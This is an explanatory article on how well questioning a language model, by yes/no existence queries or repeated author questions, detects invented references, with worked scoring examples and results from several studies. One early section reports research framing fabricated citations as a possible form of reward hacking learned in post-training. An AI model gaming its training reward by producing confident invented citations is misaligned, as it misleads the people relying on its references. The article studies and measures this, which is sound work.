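# Detecting invented references by asking a language model who wrote them

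## Invented references and the ways to check them

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text, using patterns learned from a large body of writing. People use models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find literature and draft reference lists, and some of the works in those lists do not exist. An invented reference is a work that the model cites by title but has made up. Researchers also call it a "hallucinated" or "fabricated" reference. It seldom looks odd, because it has a sensible title and often authors, a journal and a year as well.

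The usual way to catch an invented reference is to look it up. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) proposed questioning the model that produced it instead. They ask the model whether the work exists, or ask it several times who wrote the work, and judge the reference by the answers.

### How a model comes to invent a title

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. No step checks the text against a catalogue. A famous textbook's title usually comes out right anyway, because it occurs so often in the training data that nearly all the probability falls on the right token each time. But on a narrow research topic, the training data may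 hold dozens of titles that share most of their words, so halfway through a title several continuations fit about equally well. The output can then begin as one real title and end as another.

When Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for references on a topic in computer science, one of the titles it gave was "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". A web search for that exact title returned nothing, but there are real works called "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control for Grid Computing" and "Access Control in Cloud Computing". The invented title likely joins the start of the first to the end of the second, but this is a guess, and Agrawal and colleagues offer it as one possibility among many. They saw similar blends in many of the invented titles, along with formulaic ones such as "A survey on X" for a topic X that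 has no such survey.

This leaves open why the model produces a title at all instead of saying it has none. One explanation is that standard training and testing reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) takes this explanation from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues. Naboulsi compared base models, which are raw text predictors, with versions that had gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invention in the post-trained versions but not in the base models. Across twelve openly available versions, the effect of asking differed between the two groups by 47.8 percentage points. This fits the explanation, but Naboulsi does not regard it as proof. An assistant that has simply learned to follow instructions will also supply citations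 on request, whether or not it has any.

### Grounded is different from correct

A statement is grounded if it is based on something in the model's training data, and correct if it is true. Statements are usually both or neither, and an invented reference is neither. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of the belief that people use only 10% of their brains. A model that repeats it is making a grounded statement, because plenty of text says the same, but the belief is false. A model could also guess the title of a real paper that was not in its training data, which would be correct but not grounded. Agrawal and colleagues found this to be quite rare.

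The distinction limits what we can learn by questioning a model. A model will probably give consistent answers about the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because its training data contain a consistent version of the story. Its answers can at best show that a statement has some basis in the training data, and that basis may be a popular mistake.

Testing whether a statement is grounded would strictly require searching the training data, which outsiders can rarely do. Titles are easier to check because anyone can search the web for their exact wording, whereas a claim like the one about brains has no fixed wording to search for. A string of seven or eight words is unlikely to appear online by accident, and authors and publishers make real titles public so that readers can find them. Agrawal and colleagues therefore searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and counted it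 as grounded if the search returned any results. Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One person's labels matched the Bing results for all 100 titles, and the other three each matched on 99. Agrawal and colleagues compare invented references to the fruit fly, which biologists find convenient to study before moving on to messier organisms.

The line between invented and real references is still a little blurry. The hand-labeling rules counted "Theory of Computation: Design and Practise" as invented, even though a work called "Theory of Computation" exists, but accepted a title that was missing only the word "an". Web search is also only a stand-in for checking the training data, because a paper published after the model was trained would pass the search without being grounded in that data.

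### Sampling, temperature and independent sessions

The software usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw, called sampling, so the same question can get different answers. Temperature controls how much they differ. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three surnames have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1, the draw uses those probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5, the first rises to about 0.78 and the last falls to about 0.02. Temperature 0 is a special case in which the software always takes the most likely token.

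Comparing repeated answers is useful only if the answers can vary. At temperature 0, a model would name the same author every time, or very nearly, even if that author was only slightly more probable than the others, so ten answers would be no more informative than one. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used temperature 1 when they asked a question more than once and 0 when they asked it once. Ordinary users may not be able to choose the temperature. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three models through their public websites, none of which let the user change it.

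Each repeated question also needs an independent session, meaning a new conversation without the model's earlier answers. A model predicts from everything in the current conversation, including its own words. If it has just named three authors and is asked the same question again, it will most likely repeat those names, real or not, and the agreement would then come from copying.

### Measuring how well a check works

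A check on references often gives each one a score, say from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that seem real. Suppose six real references score 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and four invented ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.0. The real references score higher on average, but the two groups overlap.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen real reference scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Six real and four invented references make 24 pairs. The three highest-scoring real references each score higher than all four invented ones, those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three, and the one at 0.1 scores higher only than the one at 0.0. The real reference therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, an AUC of about 0.79. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect check would give 1.

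To use the scores, someone has to choose a cut-off and accept everything above it. The false discovery rate is the share of references accepted as real that are in fact invented. It generally falls as the cut-off rises, at the price of throwing away real works:

| Lowest score accepted | References accepted | Invented among them | False discovery rate | Real references kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
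| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 3 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4 of 6 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 5 of 6 |

Unlike AUC, the false discovery rate depends on what share of the references are invented. If the list had three times as many invented references, with the same spread of scores, AUC would stay at 0.79. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the accepted list would hold four real works and three invented ones, raising the false discovery rate from 20% to 43%. A check that works well for one model can therefore work badly for another that invents more references.

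### How often current models invent references

Without web search, the rate is still high. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it. They counted a reference as invented when its title matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar, four large indexes of scholarly work. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were invented. That total includes some small and old models, and the rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. The task may have been harder than most, because 50 of the 69 removed references were themselves published inventions.

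Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in that study, inventing a reference in 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to give one in 52.1%. Among the responses where it did answer, the share was 21.3%. Telling a model not to invent references does not always prevent it. Seifi and Seyfi gave that instruction explicitly, with web search off, and still counted 27 inventions in 100 references from GPT-5.3, 50 from Grok-4 and 8 from DeepSeek-V3.

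Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, examined 2,736 references on orthopaedic surgery that ChatGPT produced with web search available, and counted 195 (7.13%) as invented. That count included works missing from PubMed as well as works that do not exist, so a few of the 195 may be real. They also did not record when ChatGPT ran a search.

The two studies used different models, questions and definitions, so search may not account for the whole difference between 35% and 7%. *GhostCite* (2026), which covers 13 models, reports no consistent effect from switching online search on. List length also seems to matter. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test in cardiology, no tool invented any references in lists of up to ten. When the testers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references,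 all after the eleventh entry.

### Looking references up

The standard check is to compare a reference with an index of published work, and software now does most of this. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical tool. A small language model splits the reference into title, authors, venue and year. The tool then searches Semantic Scholar, a free index of over two hundred million papers, for the closest matches. It rates the similarity of the title, authors and venue from 0 to 100, and weights them 60%, 25% and 15% in the final score. It labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below that. An invented reference with a title similarity of 95, no matching author and a venue similarity of 50 would therefore score 64.5 and be labelled "partial".

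Neralla and colleagues tested the tool on 100 references already known to be invented, all from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. It withheld "verified" from 94 of them but labelled only 66 "likely hallucinated". Wrong authors usually exposed the inventions, since many of the titles closely resembled real ones. Some of the six misses occurred because the tool uses the title score in place of the author score when it cannot make out the authors. The example above would then score 88 and pass. The test contained no real references, so it cannot show how often the tool casts doubt on a genuine one. This could well happen, because an obscure work may be missing from the index.

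A look-up can also be inconclusive. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) looked up references in two indexes. Depending on the model and the prompt, 36% to 61% of the references had a match that was neither good nor clearly bad. They checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were invented and four were real, but they couldn't settle the other 15. Someone has to check such unclear references by hand. According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), the detection company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, for a manual check.

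### Why question the model instead

For checking references alone, looking them up in an index is better than questioning the model. Agrawal and colleagues say so, and they call their own procedure only partly reliable and too expensive to be practical. Questioning the model needs no index, but this advantage is small in a field that good indexes cover.

The more interesting reason to ask the model is that its answers are evidence of what it knows. An index can show that a work does not exist, but not whether anything inside the model separates that title from a real one. If a model produces an invented title and its later answers mark the title as doubtful, then it already had the information needed to avoid the mistake. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that part of the fault would then lie in the way the model generates text, which developers might be able to change without retraining it.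 Current models show hints of such information. In the test by Seifi and Seyfi, 54.1% of the invented references came without an identifying number such as a DOI, against 26.0% of the others. They see this as partial awareness in GPT-5.3 and Grok-4, but not in DeepSeek-V3, which attached a number to all eight of its invented references.

A model can also invent kinds of things that have no complete index, such as technical terms or incidents in the life of a minor historical figure. A web search that finds nothing proves little here, because a real term or incident might also have left no trace online. Agrawal and colleagues chose references because it is easy to establish whether a reference is real. This let them test the questions before anyone relied on them in cases that are harder to check.

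## Asking whether a work exists and asking who wrote it

Both procedures use only a title. Agrawal and colleagues ignore any authors, journal or year the model supplied with it, because a title is less ambiguous than a list of names, which people spell and abbreviate in different ways. In their experiments, they asked a model for five existing references on a topic, then questioned the same model about each title separately. The procedures would run just as well on a title from elsewhere.

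A direct query is a yes/no question about whether the work exists. An indirect query is an open question about some detail of the work, usually its authors, and does not mention whether the work exists. Each procedure repeats its question and turns the answers into a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score suggests that the work is real.

### The direct query

Agrawal and colleagues wrote three versions of the direct query. They differ in what the model sees before the question.

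| Version | What comes before the question | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Nothing | Does the reference "[title]" exist? |
| Assistant's suggestion | A user asks for a famous reference, and an assistant replies with the title | Does the above reference exist? |
| List of titles | Five titles on a research topic, with a note that a language model generated them | Does the reference with title #3 exist? |

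All three versions end with an instruction to answer only yes or no. In the second version, the software sends a prewritten exchange along with the question, so the session is still independent of the one that produced the title. The third version lists the five titles that the model gave for that topic and identifies the one under test by number.

They asked the question ten times at temperature 1, each time in an independent session. The score is the fraction of answers that contained the word "yes", so eight out of ten gives 0.8. Any other answer, including a blank one, counted as a "no".

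The share of "yes" among the ten answers estimates the probability that the model assigns to "yes". The software already has this probability, and reading it directly would take less computation and be more exact, but it was not available for ChatGPT, and Agrawal and colleagues wanted to treat all their models alike. Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 0.8, the number of "yes" answers will fall between six and ten about 97% of the time. A score of 0.8 also does not mean that the work has an 80% chance of existing. Agrawal and colleagues use the scores only to rank titles and to try out different cut-offs.

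### Where the yes/no question comes from

Having a model judge its own output in this way goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They tested language models that are now several generations old. They first had the model answer a question, such as who the first US president was. Then they showed it the question again with its own answer as a "proposed answer", and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True).

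Across tests of trivia, arithmetic and programming, the largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 50%. But models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers written by people, because they tended to rate their own as more plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was also close to 50% for most answers, so it did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

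Kadavath and colleagues got better results on short-answer questions by showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them. The list version of the direct query adapts this method. In their example, the question is who the third US president was, and the five attempts are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. Only one name can be right, and the repetition of Jefferson is a clue. Five titles on automated planning are not competing answers, since all of them might exist, or none. The list probably does more to show the model where the title came from than to help it compare titles.

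### How wording sways a yes/no answer

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate their templates with the title "Principles of Artificial Intelligence: Planning". The model answered "no" when the title appeared as an assistant's suggestion and "yes" when it appeared in the list. A single answer to each is weak evidence that the wording mattered, because sampling alone could change either answer. The researchers were concerned about wording from the start, especially that of the bare question. Unlike the other two versions, it gives no hint that the title might be invented, so a model may treat the title as real.

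Newer research has found that models can also be biased toward "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models label legal texts by choosing between two options, such as "valid" and "void". He then rephrased the choice as a yes/no question, such as whether the clause was valid. On the English texts, GPT-4o chose the label equivalent to "no" 37% of the time, but answered "no" to the yes/no question 63% of the time. The other four models shifted in the same direction. The German and Polish texts showed no clear pattern.

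Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", regardless of its meaning. He bases this partly on a version that asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. But his counts for that version seem to fit better with a bias against whatever statement the question puts forward. GPT-4o had chosen the first label (the "valid" side) 2,129 times in the neutral version, so if it were consistent, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question just as often. GPT-4o did so 1,476 times, and the other four models also fell short of their neutral counts. With either bias, asking "Does this reference exist?" would produce too few yeses.

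Other models lean towards "yes". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models 14,320 short logic questions, such as whether someone who is "probably" at a party "might" be there. Most models favoured one answer regardless of the logic, some "yes" and others "no". To avoid mistaking this preference for skill, Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance on this measure. Neither Hasan and colleagues nor Braun asked about references, so the size of the effect could be quite different for those questions.

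A consistent bias toward "yes" or "no" need not ruin the direct query, which only requires real titles to score higher than invented ones. The bias becomes a problem when it pushes most scores close to the maximum or minimum. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of answering "yes" for a real title and a 95% chance for an invented one. If it is asked ten times about each, the real title will get ten yeses about 90% of the time and the invented one about 60% of the time, so more than half of such pairs will tie at a perfect score.

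### The indirect query

For the indirect query, Agrawal and colleagues ask the model who wrote the reference. They tell it to list only the names, first name before last name, separated by commas, and not to mention the reference itself. They ask this in three independent sessions at temperature 1 and keep the first 100 characters of each answer, enough for about six names.

The same model then compares the three lists. A second prompt gives it two of the lists and instructions to rate how much the names overlap, from 0 to 100%, ignoring small differences such as middle initials and accents. The prompt also calls for a justification, but only the number goes into the score. The software divides the number by 100, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. If the model gives no number, the overlap counts as 0. The second prompt runs three times, once for each pair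 of lists, and the agreement score is the average of the three overlaps.

A simpler program could compare the names letter by letter, which is called string matching. This would take less computation, but it would treat "J. García" and "José Garcia" as two people unless someone wrote rules for initials, accents, and everything else that can vary in a name. Agrawal and colleagues considered this a difficult problem that language models are well suited to, so they used the model to compare the names.

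That choice introduces its own errors. Two researchers can share a name, and a model comparing the two lists cannot tell them apart. Agrawal and colleagues warn that their procedure may work less well for groups of people whose names vary less.

The prompt also doesn't define percentage of overlap. Suppose one answer lists four authors and another lists only two of those four. The model could score the overlap as 50%, because the answers share two of the four names, or as 100%, because every name in the shorter list is also in the longer one. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for catching false statements, avoids this ambiguity by using a fixed formula, the Jaccard similarity. It breaks each answer into separate claims, then divides the number of claims that two answers share by the number that appear in either. For the two author lists, the result would always be 0.5. *HalluScan*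 uses five answers at temperature 0.7 and subtracts the average similarity from 1, so a high score means disagreement.

The definition matters most when a model gets only some of a real paper's authors right. Topaz and colleagues found that when models got the authors wrong, they typically kept the correct first author and invented the rest. If two sessions return the same first author but three different coauthors each, they share one name out of seven. Their Jaccard similarity is then 0.14, even though the work exists and the shared name is correct.

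The second prompt includes the rule that any answer that is not a list of authors gets an overlap of 0. A model asked about an unfamiliar title may reply that it could not find the reference. Without this rule, a comparison could rate three such replies as full agreement because they are nearly identical, and the model's failure to recognise the work would count as evidence that the work exists.

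The rule treats every refusal as a sign of invention, so a real but obscure paper will score 0 if the model declines to name its authors. This probably matters more now than in 2023, at least for models that refuse often. When Topaz and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 for references, it declined about half the time.

### From three lists to one score

Call the answers A₁ to Aₙ, and write o(Aⱼ, Aₖ) for the overlap between two of them. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the agreement score is

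S = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ o(Aⱼ, Aₖ), summed over all pairs with j < k.

With three answers this is just (o₁₂ + o₁₃ + o₂₃) / 3.

Agrawal and colleagues give the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" as an example. The first session named Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein. The second named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, and the third Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff. No name appears in more than one list, so all three overlaps are 0, and

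S = (0 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.

The direct query gave a very different result for the same title. Eight of the ten answers were "yes", for a score of 0.8.

Now suppose that the second session had given the same four names as the first, while the third still named Rao and Yehudayoff. The first two lists overlap completely and the third shares nothing with either, so

S = (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1/3.

When two of three answers match, the score is 1/3, because the formula averages over pairs of answers and only one of the three pairs matches. If each pair of lists either matches completely or not at all, the score can only be 0, 1/3 or 1. It can't be 2/3, because if two pairs match, the third must match as well. Other values come from partial overlaps, or from the model rating the same kind of pair differently on different occasions.

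A score of 1/3 is weak evidence on its own of whether a title is real. ChatGPT got this score both for "Introduction to Atmospheric Chemistry", a real title, and for "Cross-Platform Verification of Web Applications", for which the web search found nothing.

More sessions would make the score finer, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Three sessions need three author questions and three comparisons, or six prompts in all. Five sessions need 15 prompts, and ten need 55.

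### The analogy with separate witnesses

Agrawal and colleagues took the idea for the indirect query from police interviews. Guidance for detectives recommends interviewing witnesses separately and asking open questions. If several witnesses give matching descriptions of what a suspect was holding, this is better evidence than if each of them says "yes" when asked whether the suspect had a gun in the right hand. A witness who saw nothing can easily guess "yes" but would struggle to guess the same details as a witness in another room.

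Research on interviews gives this argument only limited support. *The inconsistent suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2013) reviews experiments in which some people told the truth and others lied on instruction. In ordinary interviews, adults who lied were usually as consistent as those who told the truth, and sometimes more so. *The devil is in the detail* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes earlier research as showing that truth tellers are no more consistent than liars over several interviews.

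The experiments closest to the analogy involve people who tell a shared story in separate interviews. In one experiment by Wagenaar and Dalderop, six pairs of people visited a zoo and six other pairs made up a visit. The pairs who made up a visit agreed with each other more than the pairs who went.

Vredeveldt and colleagues also measured how informative consistency was by dividing how often it occurs among truth tellers by how often it occurs among liars. A ratio of 1 means it carries no information. The studies they reviewed gave ratios from 0.5, where consistency was more common among liars, up to 2. For comparison, they put the ratio for a properly conducted eyewitness identification at around 15.

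The usual explanation for liars' consistency is that they prepare a story and repeat it, while honest people rebuild theirs from memory each time and get some of it wrong. A language model in independent sessions cannot rehearse an answer with its other sessions or look up what it said in them, so the main reason for liars' consistency does not apply to it.

When experimenters take that advantage away from people, the results look more like what Agrawal and colleagues had in mind. In another study that Vredeveldt and colleagues cover, some pairs had lunch together and others invented a lunch. Members of lying and truthful pairs contradicted each other about equally when interviewers asked what they had done in the restaurant, a question the liars could expect, but the liars contradicted each other more when asked who had finished eating first. Asking who wrote a paper is like the second question,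 because the model did not need an answer to it to produce the title. Even so, unexpected questions produced only small to medium differences between liars and truth tellers.

The advice to ask open questions also has exceptions. Vredeveldt and colleagues describe an experiment in which the interviewer already held evidence against the suspects. Specific questions exposed lies better than an invitation to tell the whole story, which let liars leave out whatever might incriminate them. The experiment compared statements with evidence rather than with each other, so it is only loosely relevant to the indirect query. But it suggests that the author question works partly because it calls for one specific answer.

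The analogy is limited because the three sessions are the same model. Separate witnesses have separate memories, whereas the sessions draw from the same probabilities and can settle on the same plausible name without any record of the work. The other half of the explanation for human inconsistency may also apply, because a model that has learned a real paper poorly could produce a different author list each time. The interview research therefore shows at best that the idea is worth trying, and evidence that it works has to come from tests on references. In those tests, the indirect query did better than the direct query for GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the two did about equally well for GPT-4.

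### Conditions of use

Anyone running either procedure should first switch off web search. With search on, the model can report what it finds online. Three sessions that find the same page will name the same authors, even for a paper missing from the training data, so their agreement is no evidence of what the model learned in training. A user willing to rely on the web would do better to search for the title directly.

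The sessions also have to be independent. In a chat product, this means opening a new conversation each time and turning off any feature that carries information between conversations. The user should paste in only the title, because the model can copy any author names included with it.

The temperature has to be above zero, but there is no agreed value. Agrawal and colleagues used 1 and *HalluScan* used 0.7. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, describes SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that applies the same reasoning to text in general. It repeats a prompt with slight randomness, on the assumption that factual answers will stay the same while invented ones vary.

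The same temperature may not produce the same amount of variation in every model. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a post-trained assistant and found that its probabilities no longer matched how often it was right. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. They explain that post-training tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earned the most reward. If that also happens with author names, an assistant at temperature 1 could repeat one guess where a raw text predictor would have given several, and invented references would score too high. Their test used multiple-choice questions and a 2022 model, so it is only a reason to check, for example by running the procedure on a few titles the user has made up and seeing whether the answers vary.

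People who cannot set the temperature can vary the wording instead. The 2025 survey describes methods that ask paraphrased versions of a question and compare the answers. Another option is to ask different models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which tested ten models from seven providers, proposes filtering citations by whether several models agree on them, and reports that this lowers the rate of invented citations. This test measures something slightly different, because a real paper that only one of the models has learned about would fail it.

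### What it costs

Agrawal and colleagues call their own methods "impractically expensive", and their token counts help to explain why. With GPT-4, producing one title took about 105 tokens on average, counting both the prompt and the answer. The indirect query took about 584 tokens per title, and the bare direct query took about 288. The list version took 976 because the software had to send all five titles ten times. Running the indirect query and all three direct queries used about 20 times as many tokens as producing the title.

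The whole experiment, with 1,000 titles from each of three models, cost $412 at May 2023 prices, including $75 for the Bing searches. GPT-4 accounted for $74, or about 7 cents per title for all queries. The indirect query alone cost around 2 cents per title, judging by its share of the tokens.

By that estimate, someone could have checked a list of 30 references for about 60 cents, which is not impractical. Calling the procedure impractical makes more sense for a company that would have to run it on every reference in every answer. It also makes sense because a Bing search cost about the same as the indirect query, at 2.5 cents per title, and Agrawal and colleagues treated the search results as the truth when they marked the model's answers. Most people who build checking tools today have concluded that it is better to look references up. Neralla and colleagues, for example, regard this as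 the natural design for checking references in bulk, "rather than asking a model what it believes".

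## How well each question separates real from invented references

To compare the two procedures, Agrawal and colleagues needed many titles, some real and some invented. They randomly picked 200 of the 543 most detailed topics in the ACM Computing Classification System, a standard subject list for computer science. For each topic, they asked each model to list five existing references, which gave 1,000 titles per model.

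Agrawal and colleagues did this with six models. Three were OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4. The other three were chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The first version of the paper, from May 2023, covered only the OpenAI models, and the version published in March 2024 added Llama 2. Developers have since replaced all six models, so the results describe an early generation of assistants.

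Each model answered questions only about titles it had generated, as it would if someone were checking its reference list. Every model therefore had a different test, which was easier for a model with crude inventions than for one with convincing inventions, regardless of how much either had learned about the literature.

### Labels and rates of invention

The results depend on knowing which titles are real. Agrawal and colleagues tried academic indexes such as Semantic Scholar, but these lacked many real works, so the researchers used the Bing search described earlier. Some of the close agreement between Bing and the four human labellers could be luck, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.96 for every pair of labellers, counting Bing as a labeller.

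That check used GPT-4's titles, and the labels for ChatGPT's titles look less reliable. The paper lists 30 randomly chosen ChatGPT titles that were labeled real based on a Bing search, along with the match a manual search found for each. Four of the 30 matches are not exact. For example, "Linear logic and its applications" matched a work on *temporal* linear logic, and "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" matched a news headline with different wording. All 30 titles in the equivalent list for GPT-4 matched exactly. A few wrong labels would not change an average over 1,000 titles much, but they matter in the small example further down.

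By these labels, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of the titles it gave as existing references, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. The rates for Llama 2 were 68.3% for the smallest version, 76.7% for the middle one and 66.2% for the largest.

### Which question did best

The table shows the AUC for each question. When a real title and an invented one get the same score, the pair counts as half a success, so a question that gives every title the same score has an AUC of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues also combined the scores of the three direct queries, and then combined those with the scores of the author question.

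| Model | Bare question | Assistant's suggestion | List of titles | Three direct queries combined | Author question | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.859 | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.927 |
| ChatGPT | 0.540 | 0.610 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| GPT-3 | 0.555 | 0.588 | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.695 | 0.710 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.504 | 0.631 | 0.572 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.702 |
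| Llama 2 13B | 0.500 | 0.686 | 0.546 | 0.696 | 0.657 | 0.723 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.501 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.575 |

For ChatGPT and GPT-3, the author question clearly beat every version of the direct query. It was also the best single question for Llama 2 70B, but its lead was only 0.027 and each figure has a margin of error of 0.04, so the lead could be due to chance.

For GPT-4, the author question and the bare question worked about equally well. The table uses values from the paper's charts, which differ slightly from the 0.878 and 0.887 given in its text. For the two smaller Llama models, the best single question was the direct query that presents the title as an assistant's suggestion. But no method worked well on either model, and none got far above chance on the 7B model.

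Combining all the questions gave the highest AUC for all six models, although on Llama 2 7B it beat the best single question by only 0.001. With ChatGPT, adding the direct queries to the author question raised the AUC from 0.782 to 0.792, so the author question alone did nearly as well as the combination. With GPT-4, the three direct queries together reached an AUC of 0.915, and adding the author question raised it to 0.927.

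For GPT-4, the direct queries were, if anything, better than the author question once their three wordings were combined. They also used more tokens, mostly because the list version is so long. The bare question alone used the fewest tokens, about half as many as the author question, and worked as well as any other single question.

Agrawal and colleagues write that their procedures generally work better on larger models. The Llama results only partly support this. The author question improved a lot between 7B and 13B but not between 13B and 70B, and the assistant's-suggestion version got worse from 13B to 70B. The improvement is clearer across OpenAI's three models, but OpenAI has not published their sizes, and they differ in other ways.

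### Why the yes/no question failed on weaker models

On the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, the bare question has an AUC of exactly 0.500, and the charts show no margin of error for it. This would happen if the models gave the same answer about every title, real or invented. That answer was probably "yes", which is the bias the researchers had expected from this wording.

ChatGPT's AUC of 0.540 looks like a milder case of the same problem. Suppose a model answered "yes" all ten times for every real title and for 92% of the invented ones, but fewer than ten times for the other 8%. The real title would rank higher in 8% of pairs and tie in the rest, for an AUC of 0.08 + 0.92/2 = 0.54. The real answers were surely messier, but the example shows that a model can get this score even if the bare question separates only a few invented titles from real ones.

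From ChatGPT to GPT-4, the AUC of the bare question rose by 0.345, while that of the author question rose by only 0.095. The author question may mainly help with models that answer "yes" too readily, since a model cannot produce a consistent list of names just by agreeing. If so, its advantage could shrink or disappear on newer models. But this interpretation rests on two models, and some newer models tend to answer "no" instead.

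### How fair the comparison was

The design gave the direct query some advantages. Agrawal and colleagues tried three wordings of the direct query but only one of the author question, and they asked each direct query ten times but the author question three times. Wording made a large difference on some models. On Llama 2 13B, the three direct queries scored between 0.500 and 0.686, so another wording of the author question might also have scored higher. They acknowledge that their comparison may depend on the exact prompts.

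The author question also has a second step, comparing the lists, where the model can fail. Llama 2 7B could have given consistent names for real works but compared them badly, and its AUC would be the same as if it had never learned the names. Having a stronger model compare the lists would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers wanted a procedure that used only the model under test.

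My main doubt about the numbers is that the real titles may have been unusually easy. In the list of 30 from GPT-4, most are textbooks and handbooks, such as *Database System Concepts* and *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. Thousands of web pages list books like these with their authors. The invented titles often resemble narrow research papers or surveys. A high AUC on this mixture shows that GPT-4 could tell well-known books from invented titles. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could tell an obscure real paper from an invented one, which is where a reader most needs help. All the topics also came from computer science, so the results could differ in other fields.

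### What a cut-off would do to a reference list

Agrawal and colleagues plot false discovery rates, which show the share of invented references left in a filtered list. AUC does not measure this. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the author question left far fewer invented references than any direct query when the same number of references was kept. For GPT-4, the two kinds of question gave similar results.

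For ChatGPT and for GPT-4, their appendix lists 30 titles that Bing counted as real and 30 that it counted as invented, each with its agreement score from the author question. A cut-off of 0.5, for example, keeps 17 of the real titles and 1 of the invented ones for ChatGPT, and 21 real and 3 invented for GPT-4.

These counts need adjusting before they give a false discovery rate, because the models did not produce real and invented titles in equal numbers. Let *h* be the share of titles that are invented, *t* the fraction of real titles that pass the cut-off, and *f* the fraction of invented titles that pass. Then

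false discovery rate = *hf* / [*hf* + (1 − *h*)*t*].

ChatGPT's 1,000 titles included 596 invented and 404 real ones. If 1 in 30 of the invented titles and 17 in 30 of the real ones pass the filter, the filtered list would have about 20 invented titles and 229 real ones, making 8% of it invented. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 47 invented titles among 419, or 11%. Without the filter, 60% of ChatGPT's titles and 47% of GPT-4's would be invented.

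| Lowest score accepted | ChatGPT: real kept | ChatGPT: invented kept | False discovery rate | GPT-4: real kept | GPT-4: invented kept | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | 22 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 32% | 28 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 8% | 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 11% |
| 1 | 11 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 12% | 19 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 4% |

The best cut-off differs between the two models. For ChatGPT, raising it from "anything above 0" to 0.5 removes most of the remaining invented titles. For GPT-4, the same change removes seven more real titles but only one more invented one, and the false discovery rate stays the same. Most of GPT-4's invented titles scored exactly 0, so even a very low cut-off caught them.

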